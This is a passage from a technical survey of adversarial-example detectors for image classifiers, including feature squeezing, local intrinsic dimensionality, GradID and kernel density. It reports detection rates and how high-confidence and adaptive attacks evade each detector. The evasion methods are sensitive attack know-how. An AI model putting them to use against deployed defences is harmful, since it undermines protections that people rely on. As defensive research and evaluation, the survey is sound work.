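
The overall rates depend heavily on the mix of attacks. Six of the eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 are versions of CW, and the detector caught almost all of those. Weighting FGSM, BIM and CW equally would give an average of about 58% instead of 84.5%.

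The samples are also small, with about 50 test images per attack. The 20.8% detection rate for FGSM on CIFAR-10 is consistent with 10 detections in 48 images, and the 55% rate for BIM with 22 in 40. If those counts are right, the 95% confidence intervals are about 12–34% for FGSM and 40–69% for BIM. The exact rates are uncertain, but both are clearly far below the rates for CW.

Feature squeezing detects far fewer attacks when the limit on false alarms is stricter. When Xu and colleagues lowered its false positive rate on CIFAR-10 to 1.28%, to compare it with MagNet at the same setting, the share of successful attacks it detected fell from 84.5% to 61.9%. MagNet detected 50.5%. On MNIST, at a false positive rate of 0.40%, MagNet detected 95.6% and feature squeezing detected 78.8%.

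The quality of the classifier also matters. In *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, an earlier test on CW alone, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) used only the median filter and a weaker CIFAR-10 network, which labelled 78.3% of clean images correctly. They detected 95.3% of the attacks but flagged 20.3% of clean images. They attributed the false alarms to the weak network, whose predictions on many clean images changed when the images were squeezed. Their threshold also contributed, because they chose it to maximise accuracy on a training set that was half adversarial, with no limit on false alarms.

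### Does the size of the change explain the misses?

Surprisingly, the detector does worst against FGSM and BIM, which are both older and simpler than CW. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because FGSM and BIM make larger changes than CW, while the squeezers suit small ones. They made a similar point about the earlier test, writing that simple squeezing works so well against CW because CW succeeds in changing an image as little as possible.

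The squeezers often fail to undo FGSM and BIM attacks. The median filter raised the network's accuracy from 15% to only 38% on FGSM images and from 8% to 56% on BIM images. On images from the $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ versions of CW, it raised accuracy from 0% to between 83% and 87%. When the squeezed image keeps the wrong label, the network's predictions before and after squeezing tend to be similar, so the detection score stays low.

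But the size of the changes alone doesn't explain the paper's measurements. On CIFAR-10, BIM changed pixels by at most 0.008, with an average $L_2$ change of 0.368. The $L_\infty$ version of CW, aimed at the next class, made larger changes by both measures (0.012 and 0.446), yet the detector caught 98.1% of those images and only 55% of the BIM images. On ImageNet, the $L_\infty$ version of CW aimed at the least likely class also made larger changes than BIM by both measures, and the detector caught all of those images.

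On the colour datasets, the three untargeted attacks have the lowest detection rates. An untargeted attack can move the image into whichever wrong class is easiest to reach, often one it already resembles, so the wrong label may survive squeezing. A targeted attack has to move the image into a specific class that it may not resemble at all, so a small disturbance may be enough to change the label. This explanation is a guess, but a later experiment gives it some support. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, attacked the same CIFAR-10 network with targeted and untargeted forms of the $L_2$ version of CW, using a kappa of 10. The untargeted attack got past the joint detector on 32% of images and the targeted attacks on none, even though the untargeted attack made smaller changes.

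### Later results for PGD

Xu and colleagues did not test PGD. The closest attack in their table is BIM, and *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) treats PGD and BIM as the same attack. The BIM results are still not reliable estimates for PGD at today's usual budget, because Xu and colleagues gave BIM a budget of only 0.008 (about 2/255) on CIFAR-10.

Aldahdooh and colleagues later tested feature squeezing against PGD at several budgets. They used the same kinds of squeezer on their own networks and set a false positive rate of about 5%. All the attacks were untargeted, and none were designed to evade the detector. The table gives detection rates in per cent.

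| Attack and budget | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $L_2$, 0.3125 | 67.1 | 59.3 | not tested |
| PGD, $L_2$, 0.5 | 45.4 | 37.6 | 51.8 |
| PGD, $L_2$, 1 | not tested | 9.9 | 28.3 |
| PGD, $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 8.2 | 10.4 | 9.7 |
| PGD, $L_\infty$, 16/255 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 29.3 | 47.5 | 23.0 |
| FGSM, 16/255 | 35.3 | 51.9 | 23.9 |
| CW, $L_\infty$, kappa 0 | 56.2 | 67.0 | 24.8 |

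With a budget of 8/255, feature squeezing caught about one PGD image in ten on each of the three colour datasets, which is not much better than flagging images at random. On MNIST, it caught 95.2% of PGD images even with a budget of 64/255.

Detection of PGD falls steadily as the budget grows. Aldahdooh and colleagues attribute this to the squeezers being designed for small distortions, as Xu and colleagues did for BIM. But detection of FGSM shows no such decline. At a budget of 16/255, FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full amount, so its change is at least about as large as PGD's, yet the detector catches 35.3% of FGSM images on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% of PGD images. This is probably because PGD's many steps can leave the image so deep inside the wrong class that squeezing doesn't move it out.

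The softmax function makes this worse for the defender because it can turn a large change in the logits into a small change in probability. If the wrong class in a two-class network leads by 10 in the logits and squeezing cuts the lead to 4, its probability only drops from 99.995% to 98.2%. That gives a score of about 0.036, while the threshold on CIFAR-10 is over 30 times higher.

The table also shows a detection rate of 56.2% for CW, much lower than the 98.1% or more that Xu and colleagues found for the $L_\infty$ version on CIFAR-10. The gap may be because the later attack was untargeted, used a kappa of 0, or ran on a different network.

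### Stronger settings of the same attacks

Sharma and Chen kept the networks, squeezers and thresholds of the original experiments and changed only the strength of the attacks. For CW, they raised kappa from 10, the value Xu and colleagues had used. They did not adapt the attacks to the detector, so this was still a static test. For CIFAR-10 they report the following success rates, where success presumably means fooling the classifier without setting off the detector. The last two columns give the average size of the untargeted attack's change to the image.

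| Kappa | Untargeted | Next class | Least likely class | $L_2$ change | Largest pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 0% | 0% | 0.27 | 0.033 |
| 30 | 78% | 51% | 6% | 0.71 | 0.073 |
| 50 | 96% | 98% | 94% | 1.42 | 0.130 |
| 70 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.83 | 0.243 |

The near-perfect detection of CW in the original results holds only for targeted attacks at low confidence. A higher confidence setting (kappa) places the image further inside the wrong class, so the wrong label survives squeezing.

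Sharma and Chen describe the visual distortion as minimal. This is debatable at a kappa of 70, where the largest change to any pixel value in an image averages 62 levels out of 255. The result at a kappa of 30 seems more damaging for the defence, because the untargeted attack gets past it on 78% of images with an average $L_2$ change of 0.71. That is less than half the $L_2$ length of changing every pixel value by 8/255.

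They also ran BIM with ten steps, raising the limit on how much each pixel could change. On CIFAR-10, the untargeted version succeeded on every image once that limit reached about 0.07, or 18/255. Another attack, EAD, penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes as well as the sum of their squares, which tends to concentrate the change in fewer pixels. On CIFAR-10, it did slightly better than CW at a kappa of 10 and about the same at higher values.

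MNIST was harder to attack. In the untargeted case, CW needed a kappa of 40 to reach an 87% success rate, where the most altered pixel changed by an average of 0.83, most of the way from black to white. EAD reached 80% at a kappa of 20, compared with 15% for CW, but it changed its most altered pixel by even more. BIM reached its best success rate only with changes that Sharma and Chen acknowledge are clearly visible.

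### Attacks that target the squeezers

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. Feature squeezing was one of its three test cases, and the attacker had full knowledge of the squeezers.

The attack by He and colleagues adapts the CW search. It runs the classifier on both the image and its median-smoothed version, and follows both gradients at once to push both predictions towards the wrong answer. Rounding blocks this approach because a tiny change in a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, which makes the gradient zero. The attack therefore leaves the rounded image out of the gradient. It runs the search several times from random starting points, checks the full score of each resulting image, and keeps only the misclassified images that score below the threshold.

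The attack succeeded on every image in both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the average $L_2$ change was 0.60, compared with 0.21 for an undefended network. The adversarial images scored 0.168 on average, lower than the 0.225 for the clean originals. Lowering the threshold would not have helped, because it would have flagged the typical clean image first.

He and colleagues also attacked each squeezer separately. The median filter gave no protection. On CIFAR-10, the average change needed was 0.205 with the filter and 0.214 without it. Rounding to three bits raised it to 0.945, but that figure likely overstates the protection rounding gives. A smaller change was enough to fool the combined detector, even though an image that passes it must also fool the classifier after rounding. The search against rounding alone therefore probably missed the smallest changes that would have worked.

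The detector they attacked came from an earlier version of the feature squeezing work. It had no non-local filter and used a threshold of 0.3076, which Xu and colleagues had chosen for MNIST.

### The reply, and what it leaves open

Xu and colleagues tested their final MNIST detector, with its much lower threshold of 0.0029, against the attack code of He and colleagues. The attack succeeded on 68% of images when untargeted, 44% when aimed at the next class and 24% when aimed at the least likely class. They pointed out that the attack could change pixels without limit and often produced digits that people would find suspicious or unreadable. When they capped the change to each pixel at 0.3, a common limit for MNIST, the success rates fell to 1%, 0% and 0%.

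Xu and colleagues also tried making the squeezer unpredictable by drawing the cut-off for rounding pixels at random from a normal distribution centred on 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.0625, instead of fixing it at 0.5. An attacker can respond by searching for an image that works for several cut-offs at once, and they tested this with cut-offs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6.

| MNIST detector | Untargeted | Next class | Least likely class |
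|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off | 68% | 44% | 24% |
| Fixed cut-off, changes capped at 0.3 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random cut-off, original attack | 17.0% | 16.2% | 7.6% |
| Random cut-off, attack on three cut-offs | 46.5% | 34.5% | 28.5% |

Most of the benefit of a random cut-off disappears once the attacker adapts to it. When targeting the least likely class, the attacker did slightly better than against the fixed cut-off, although the changes were larger, with an average $L_2$ length of 5.76 instead of 4.67.

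The result with the cap is the strongest part of the reply, but it may overstate the protection. Xu and colleagues write that they "clipped the perturbations", which suggests that they cut finished adversarial images back to the limit instead of searching for new ones inside it. The original search was designed to keep the $L_2$ change small and did not limit the largest change to any pixel. An attack that applied the cap from the start, as PGD does, might succeed more often.

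All of these experiments used MNIST. Xu and colleagues did not test the full CIFAR-10 and ImageNet detectors against an adaptive attacker because they had no version of the non-local filter that would run inside the attack code. They randomized only the black-and-white cut-off, which the colour detectors don't use.

Feature squeezing would probably do worse on colour images. Xu and colleagues credit part of the protection on MNIST to the tiny threshold, but the CIFAR-10 threshold is almost 400 times higher, and the adversarial images that He and colleagues made for CIFAR-10 scored far below it on average. However, the two groups used different networks, and the non-local filter could still catch some of these images. Visible distortion is also less of an obstacle for the attacker, because He and colleagues needed an average $L_2$ change of only 0.60 on CIFAR-10, compared with 4.76 on MNIST.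 Sharma and Chen got past the full CIFAR-10 detector without taking it into account, so an attacker who does take it into account should need no larger changes than they did.

### Comparing logits, labels or a second network

A detector by Liang and colleagues, described in a review by Aldahdooh and colleagues, also compares a network's output before and after a change to the image. It reduces the number of pixel levels and smooths the image, adjusting the strength to the image's entropy, a measure of how varied its pixels are, and raises an alarm if the label changes. This method needs no threshold on the probabilities, but without one the defender loses direct control over false alarms. On CIFAR-10, the 2 by 2 median filter lowers clean accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points, so a detector that used this filter and flagged every label change would flag at least that share of clean images.

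Roth and colleagues add random noise to the image and look at the logits. If the network labels the image $y$, they measure how much the noise raises the logit of every other class $z$ relative to that of $y$:

$$g_{y,z}(x,\eta) = \left[Z(x+\eta)_z - Z(x+\eta)_y\right] - \left[Z(x)_z - Z(x)_y\right].$$

Here $\eta$ is the noise. The detector averages over many noise samples, subtracts the mean for clean images of class $y$, divides by the standard deviation, and flags the image if the result exceeds a threshold for any class $z$. The idea is that noise partly undoes an adversarial change, so the logit of the true class recovers consistently, while on a clean image noise doesn't favour any particular class.

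Against PGD with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, they report a detection rate of 99% with a false positive rate below 1%. The detection rate stayed nearly the same whether the attack took 10 steps or 1,000. The attack targeted only the classifier, and the network was different from the one behind the 8.2% for feature squeezing at the same budget. Still, the gap is so large that the choice of measurement probably explains much of it. A partial recovery of the true class can show up in the logits long before the label or the probabilities change.

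The most recent detector of this kind, from *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas, 2025), runs two copies of a network side by side. The first takes the image unchanged. The second, which has had extra training on compressed images, takes a version compressed with JPEG2000, an image format that discards fine detail. Compression undoes some of the attack. On CIFAR-10 images attacked by FGSM with a budget of 0.02, the first network classified 62.7% correctly and the second 81.6%.

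Before deployment, Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas build a statistical profile of each class for each of the two networks. They do this by repeatedly comparing the average activations of random groups of clean images in the layer before the output. To test a new image, they make a batch of slightly noisy copies and measure how far the batch lies from every class profile. This gives one list of distances per network. The detector's score is the Euclidean distance between the two lists, not a direct comparison of the two predictions. For a clean image, the distance to each class should be about the same in both networks.

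They report detection rates of 100% for FGSM, 100% for PGD and 97.8% for CW on CIFAR-10, and between 97.1% and 100% on a 50-class set of ImageNet pictures. These rates would solve feature squeezing's problem with FGSM and PGD, but there are reasons for caution. They chose the threshold so that every clean test image passed and don't report false alarms on a separate set, so the false positive rate on new images is unknown. They also wanted the threshold to "give good results on the adversarial data", which suggests that attacked images influenced the choice. They give no budget for PGD and no confidence setting for CW.

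Their detection rates also seem to cover every attacked image, including those that the network still labelled correctly, which for FGSM on CIFAR-10 was more than half. Catching every attacked image would mean that the detector responds to the perturbation itself, even when the attack fails. That would be useful, but including failed attacks makes the rates hard to compare with those of Xu and colleagues, who count only successful ones. Their detector flagged just 22% of the failed attacks on CIFAR-10. Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas report no adaptive attack. The obvious one to try would follow the gradients of both networks at once, as He and colleagues did with the original and smoothed images.

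## Does local intrinsic dimensionality reveal an attack?

A detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how clean images lie around an unaltered input image inside the network, whereas feature squeezing alters the image and compares the predictions. At each layer, the LID detector combines the distances from the input's activations to those of the nearest clean images into one number, which Ma and colleagues expected to be higher for adversarial examples.

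### From volume growth to an estimate

Doubling the radius of a disc makes its area four times as large, and doubling the radius of a ball makes its volume eight times as large. In $m$ dimensions volume grows as $r^m$, so anyone who knows the volumes $V_1$ and $V_2$ within two radii can work out the dimension:

$$m = \frac{\ln(V_2/V_1)}{\ln(r_2/r_1)}.$$

A data set has no volume, but one can count how many of its points lie within a given distance. If doubling the distance around an image takes in four times as many other images, the data there behave like a two-dimensional surface, however many pixels the images have. Let $F(r)$ be the probability that a randomly drawn image lies within distance $r$. Comparing two radii that are almost equal gives the LID at distance $r$,

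$$\mathrm{LID}(r) = \frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)},$$

and the LID of the point itself is the limit as $r$ shrinks to zero. If $F(r)$ is proportional to $r^m$, the formula gives exactly $m$. Real data are less regular, so the result is rarely a whole number.

Nobody knows $F$ for real images. Ma and colleagues therefore estimate the LID from the distances $r_1 \le r_2 \le \ldots \le r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours:

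$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

This is a maximum-likelihood estimate, so it picks the dimension that makes the observed distances most probable. It assumes that $F$ follows a power law close to the point. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, gives some support for that assumption.

With $k = 3$ and neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4, the ratios to the farthest distance are 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Their logarithms are −1.386, −0.693 and 0, which average −0.693, so the estimate is 1/0.693, or about 1.4. With neighbours at 3.2, 3.6 and 4, the ratios are 0.8, 0.9 and 1, the logarithms average −0.1095, and the estimate is about 9.1.

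The farthest neighbour is at distance 4 in both cases, but the estimate is much higher when the neighbours are at nearly equal distances, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its edge. In nine dimensions, a ball of half the radius has only 1/512 of the volume, so a neighbour that close would be rare. The estimate depends only on the ratios of the distances, so distances of 10, 20 and 40 would also give 1.4.

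LID can therefore separate points that have the same estimated density. Ma and colleagues construct an example with a normal point and an adversarial one that have the same kernel density. Each has 50 neighbours nearby, at an average distance of 0.19. The LID estimate is 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

### Why an attacked image should score higher

Clean images probably occupy something like a curved surface in the space of possible images, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixel values. An attacker can change every pixel value, and so can push an image off this surface. Ma and colleagues argue that the neighbours of such an image are likely to come from several surfaces. Those neighbours would span more dimensions than any single surface has, which would raise the estimate of local intrinsic dimensionality.

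The estimate can also rise simply because the image is far from all its neighbours compared with the gaps between them. If the image with neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 on a flat surface is moved 3 units straight off the surface, the distances become 3.16, 3.61 and 5 by Pythagoras, and the estimate rises from 1.4 to 3.8. At 10 units off the surface, it is about 24. The neighbours are the same three points throughout, so the number of dimensions they span hasn't changed.

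The detector always draws its neighbours from clean images, so it can't directly measure the dimension of the region where adversarial images lie. A high score shows that the image lies apart from the clean images around it. If an attacker places the image among clean images of the wrong class at the layers the detector uses, there is no reason to expect a high score.

### Small batches and many layers

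Ma and colleagues take the neighbours from minibatches of 100 clean images because searching a whole training set is slow. They measure the Euclidean distance between activations at each layer.

On CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues use 20 neighbours, a fifth of the minibatch, which is a large share for a measure meant to be local. Estimates from 20 neighbours are also noisy, and would typically be off by more than a fifth even if the distances followed the power law exactly. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the estimator is unstable on such small samples, but find that the logistic regression that combines the layers' scores more than compensates for this. Increasing the minibatch size to 1,000 improved detection further.

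The scores separate most clearly at the final softmax layer. Ma and colleagues plot the scores there for 100 clean CIFAR-10 images, 100 with random noise, and 100 altered by CW. The clean and noisy scores almost coincide, while the CW scores are well above them. The noise was as large as the attack's change, so size can't explain the difference.

### Results on the original attacks

Ma and colleagues tested the detector on equal numbers of clean, noisy and adversarial images, leaving out images that the network already got wrong. The table gives AUC in per cent. For the first three rows, they trained and tested the detector on examples from the same attack. The last row is for KD+BU, which combines kernel density and Bayesian uncertainty and which they trained in the same way for comparison.

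| Detector and dataset | FGSM | JSMA | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID, MNIST | 96.9 | 92.2 | 99.2 |
| LID, SVHN | 97.6 | 95.1 | 97.6 |
| LID, CIFAR-10 | 82.4 | 95.9 | 98.9 |
| LID, CIFAR-10, trained on FGSM only | 82.4 | 89.9 | 93.3 |
| KD+BU, CIFAR-10 | 70.4 | 88.9 | 93.8 |

On CIFAR-10, LID does much better against CW than against FGSM, which is the simpler attack. Feature squeezing showed the same pattern.

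The detector trained only on FGSM reaches 93.3% on CW, higher than on FGSM itself. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that different attacks lead to regions with similar dimensional properties. That seems a reasonable reading of these attacks, but they ran the attacks with default settings and say the resulting examples may not be the strongest available. For CW, the default was a kappa of 0, the lowest confidence setting.

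### An adaptive attack that got stuck

Ma and colleagues also tried to attack the detector. They added a term for LID to the CW objective and minimised

$$\|x - x'\|_2^2 + \alpha\left(\ell(x') + \ell_{\mathrm{LID}}(x')\right),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss for misclassification and $\ell_{\mathrm{LID}}$ penalises a high LID score at the layer just before the softmax. For each of 1,000 test images, they searched for a suitable $\alpha$ between 0.001 and 1,000,000.

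The attack failed on 100% of MNIST images, 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of SVHN images when the detector used only the layer before the softmax. It failed on every image when the detector used all layers. Ma and colleagues concluded that adding LID to the attacker's objective doesn't make detection harder. They contrasted LID with kernel density, which Carlini and Wagner had weakened considerably with a similar attack.

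In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attribute the same result to a fault in the attack. The search puts no limit on how much the image may change, so in principle it could turn a photograph of a cat into an ordinary photograph of a dog. The network would label the new image "dog", and the LID score would be normal because the photograph is normal. Such an attack can therefore always succeed, and when it doesn't, the search has got stuck.

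Athalye and colleagues attributed the problem to the image's nearest neighbours changing as the image moves. At each step, the gradient gives the direction that lowers the score for the current neighbours, but the best route may lead towards a quite different set. When they ran this kind of attack, the resulting images were either still classified correctly or still flagged by the detector.

### High-confidence examples get through

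Athalye and colleagues then dropped the LID term and attacked only the classifier, as an attacker unaware of the detector would. They aimed for high-confidence misclassification while keeping the largest pixel change small. They tested both a detector they had trained themselves on FGSM and the one that Ma and colleagues had trained on CW.

The attack cut the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 2% with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.015, just under 4/255. The detector passed 97% of the attacked images and 98% of the unaltered test images as clean, so it caught 3% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 2%, which is hardly better than chance. Athalye and colleagues don't break the 97% down by detector. Their overview of results lists an accuracy of 5% at a budget of 0.031. A larger budget shouldn't help the classifier, so the two accuracy figures may come from different runs, but both are close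 to zero.

A possible explanation is that a high-confidence image has late-layer activations that lie among those of clean images from the wrong class, where its neighbours look ordinary. This can't fully explain the result, though, because BIM images after all 50 steps presumably also lay deep inside the wrong class, and LID detected them with an AUC of 99.8% after training on the same attack.

Ma and colleagues write that LID is meant to characterise adversarial examples, "instead of being applied as a pure defense method", and they leave detection across different confidence levels to future work. Athalye and colleagues report that the LID researchers personally confirmed to them that it was not offered as a defence, but tested it anyway, partly because the failed adaptive attack had made it look hard to evade.

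The disclaimer is a fair defence of the detector, but a weaker defence of the claim that adversarial regions have high LID. If that were generally true, confident adversarial examples should have high LID too. Athalye and colleagues leave open whether high LID is a property of all adversarial examples or a by-product of certain attacks. Their experiment doesn't settle the question, because it measured the output of a logistic regression, not the LID scores. High-confidence adversarial images might still have unusual scores, in a pattern that a regression trained on other attacks doesn't recognise.

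### Training at the right confidence

Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, tested this possibility. They used Ma and colleagues' networks and trained a separate LID detector for each confidence level (kappa), using examples from the same attack at the same kappa as the test. This gives the defender information no real defender would have. They ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset.

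The table gives their results for CW on CIFAR-10 as percentages. The "mixed kappas" column is for a detector trained on all five confidence levels together.

| Kappa | AUC, same kappa | Detection rate, same kappa | Detection rate, mixed kappas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1 | 89.2 | 44.6 |
| 10 | 93.9 | 65.4 | 43.1 |
| 20 | 83.2 | 43.2 | 42.7 |
| 30 | 82.9 | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| 40 | 82.9 | 40.4 | 41.7 |

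At a kappa of 0, the AUC agrees with the 98.9% that Ma and colleagues found. At a kappa of 20, the detector catches fewer than half of the attacks, even though it was trained on that kind of image. Lu and colleagues give no false positive rates, so part of the fall in detection could come from a stricter threshold, but that can't explain the 16-point drop in AUC.

Still, an AUC of 83% is well above chance. High-confidence images do affect the LID scores, and a detector trained on such images can pick up some of the effect. This helps explain why the detection rate was 43% here but 3% in the test by Athalye and colleagues, since neither of their detectors was trained on high-confidence examples. The two tests also used different versions of the attack, so training may not explain the whole gap.

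Training on every confidence level didn't solve the problem. Lu and colleagues were surprised that the detector got worse with five times as many adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, it gets worse only on low-confidence attacks. The detection rate halves at a kappa of 0, but from 20 upwards it stays within about a percentage point of the rate for matched training. A logistic regression has only one weight per layer, so fitting the other images may mean losing the pattern that identifies low-confidence ones. Lu and colleagues don't test a more flexible classifier, which would have shown whether the regression or the LID scores caused the drop.

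MNIST was harder for the detector even at a kappa of 0, where it caught 58.6% of CW images with matched training. The rate fell to 31.5% at a kappa of 30 and rose to 48.9% at 40. The AUC at a kappa of 0 was 89.2%, ten points below the figure Ma and colleagues reported for the same dataset, and Lu and colleagues don't explain the difference. Mixed training lowered the detection rate at four of the five confidence levels.

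Attacks can also evade the detector without high confidence. Lu and colleagues tested EAD, a relative of CW that penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes. An attacker using EAD has to choose one of the successful images found during the search. At a kappa of 0 on CIFAR-10, the detector caught 42.9% of the images when the choice was based on a combination of the absolute and squared changes, and 64.7% when it was based on the absolute changes alone. It caught 89.2% of CW images. Again, each detector had been trained on the attack it faced.

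### Attacks made on another network

Lu and colleagues then made adversarial examples on a different network and tested them on the original network and its LID detector. On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged 1.0% of the CW images at a kappa of 0, 16.1% at 20 and 17.7% at 40. They concluded that LID fails to detect transferred examples.

These rates make the detector look worse than it was, because they seem to count every transferred image, and most of those attacks failed. The network still labelled 96.3% of the images correctly at a kappa of 0, and 84.5% at a kappa of 40.

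Lu and colleagues also give the classification rate after detection, which seems to be the share of all images that both pass the detector and get the correct label. If so, we can calculate the detection rate for images that fooled the network. At a kappa of 20, 9.1% of the images fooled it, and the detector flagged about half of those. At 40, it flagged about 38%. Both rates are close to those for direct attacks at the same kappa. At a kappa of 0, the detector apparently flagged none of the images that fooled the network, but these were only 3.7% of the total.

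The transfer results are stronger on MNIST, where far more of the attacks succeed. At a kappa of 40, the CW images fooled the network 95% of the time. By the same calculation, the detector flagged about 35% of the successful ones, compared with 49% of those made directly on the network. EAD did slightly better at that setting, and fewer than 1% of its images both passed the detector and got the correct label. So transfer may weaken LID somewhat, but raising the attack's confidence weakens it more.

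### LID on clean data alone

All these detectors were trained on attacks. Published tests of LID using only clean data seem to be rare, if any exist. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) still use LID as one of the baselines for their adversarial-example detector in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*.

The closest result to a clean-only test is Ma and colleagues' plot of softmax-layer scores. A defender could measure that one score on clean images and flag any input above their 95th percentile. This would probably catch many CW images at a kappa of 0, since their scores were far above the clean ones. Ma and colleagues tuned the number of neighbours on attacks, but the AUC changed little as they varied it, so the tuning probably helped the detector only slightly.

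There is less reason for optimism about other attacks. Even with attack-trained weights on all 26 layers, LID reached an AUC of only 82.4% on FGSM images from CIFAR-10, so a single unweighted layer is unlikely to do better. Results on high-confidence CW images are likely to be even worse, because Lu and colleagues found signs of the attack only with detectors trained on such images.

### GradID: the dimensionality of gradients

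*GradID* (Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki, 2025) describes a detector that applies the same kind of estimate to gradients instead of activations, and uses clean data to set its thresholds for single images. For each image, the detector computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, a list of numbers that shows how a training step on that image would change the weights. To save time, it does this only for the last layer or the last few layers. The gradients from a set of images form a cloud of points, and the detector estimates the cloud's intrinsic dimension.

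Razmjoo and colleagues expect adversarial examples to lower the intrinsic dimensionality of gradients, whereas Ma and colleagues expected them to raise the LID of activations. Razmjoo and colleagues argue that an adversarial example sits in a steep, narrow part of the loss surface, while a clean image sits in a wide, flat one. They suppose that the steepness forces the gradients into a few directions. They support this hypothesis with experiments but do not prove it.

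To test a single image, they proceed as follows:

1. They compute the gradients of a set of clean reference images (50 of them in the test on SVHN) and estimate the dimension of the set.
2. They add the new image's gradient to the set and estimate the dimension again.
3. They flag the image if the new estimate falls outside the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles for clean images.

The range has both a lower and an upper limit, so the detector can work even if the hypothesis about direction is wrong. On CIFAR-10 and MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the percentiles come from 1,000 clean images that were not used in the test.

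For CIFAR-10, they first compress each gradient to ten numbers, then apply nearly the same maximum-likelihood formula as LID with ten neighbours, and average over the set. For COCO, they use the estimator $1/\ln(r_2/r_1)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the distances to the two nearest neighbours. Like the LID estimate, it rises as the distances become more equal. Neighbours at distances 1 and 2 give 1.4, and neighbours at 3.2 and 3.6 give 8.5.

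Razmjoo and colleagues report these detection rates, in per cent:

| Dataset | FGSM | PGD | BIM | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.4 | 100 | 98.4 | 92.7 | 100 |
| MS COCO | 93.9 | 95.3 | 86.2 | 85.4 | 87.6 |

The reported overall accuracy on SVHN is 85.4% in a test with PGD and AutoAttack, a standard combination of several strong attacks. The CW attack in the table used a kappa of 2, so the 100% rate doesn't cover the high-confidence examples that defeated LID.

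Razmjoo and colleagues also compare GradID with ten other detectors, the best of which caught between 77.9% and 86.9% of each attack on CIFAR-10. They credit those figures to a 2019 paper, but most of the detectors date from 2022 or 2023, so the citation must be a mistake. This makes it hard to check their claim that GradID beats earlier methods.

False alarms are a more serious problem. A range from the 10th to the 90th percentile excludes 20% of clean images, so the detector should flag about one in five. Razmjoo and colleagues don't report a false positive rate. Xu and colleagues aimed for 5% with feature squeezing, and GradID's detection rates might be much lower at that rate of false positives.

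It is also unclear where the detector gets the image's label. The loss depends on a label, and Razmjoo and colleagues define it with the true one. Their procedure takes the test image together with a label, and they state that an attacked image keeps the true label of the original. For the last layer, the gradient with respect to the weights $W_c$ of class $c$ is

$$\nabla_{W_c} J = \left(F(x)_c - \mathbf{1}[c = y]\right) h(x),$$

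where $h(x)$ is the list of activations entering the layer, and $\mathbf{1}[c = y]$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others.

Suppose a two-class network gives a clean cat picture a 98% probability of being a cat. With the label "cat", the factors in front of $h(x)$ in the gradient are −0.02 and 0.02. After an attack, the network gives "dog" a 98% probability. With the true label, "cat", the factors become −0.98 and 0.98, so the gradient is about 49 times as large if the activations are about as large as before. With the predicted label, "dog", the factors are 0.02 and −0.02, the same size as for the clean picture.

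A detector that knows the true label could therefore find every successful attack by comparing the label with the prediction, without estimating any dimension. A deployed detector has only the prediction. If Razmjoo and colleagues used true labels for the test images, as their description suggests, the high detection rates may largely reflect the misclassification itself. Repeating the test with predicted labels would show how much the detection rates depend on knowing the true labels.

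True labels are less of a problem in their other experiment, where five clients train a shared model by sending gradients to a central server. One client computes its gradients from clean images and the other four from images attacked by FGSM, PGD, BIM or DeepFool. The server estimates the dimension of each client's batch of gradients and flags a client whose estimate is too far from that of a trusted clean set. This was right more than 95% of the time on SVHN. But the server's threshold came from comparing clean batches with adversarial ones, so this version of the detector isn't clean-only.

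Razmjoo and colleagues tried no adaptive attack on GradID and leave robustness against one to future work. An attacker who added GradID's score to the objective would probably run into the same difficulty that stopped the adaptive attack on LID, because the nearest neighbours change as the image changes. If the attack failed, that would be weak evidence for GradID, since LID withstood an adaptive attack but failed against an ordinary CW attack with raised confidence. Running that CW attack on GradID would be an easier test.

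## Can a model of clean data reveal an attack?

Many detectors model where clean images usually lie, in pixel values or in the network's activations, and flag anything that lies elsewhere. This can work only if attacked images end up where clean images are rare, and attacked colour photographs often don't.

### Kernel density in the last hidden layer

Feinman and colleagues proposed measuring how crowded the region around an image is, and Carlini and Wagner tested their detector in 2017. It uses the activations $h(x)$ of the last hidden layer, just before the logits. If the classifier gives the image the label $t$, and $X_t$ is the set of training images with that label, the density is

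$$\mathrm{KD}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s \in X_t}\exp\left(-\frac{\|h(x)-h(s)\|_2^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

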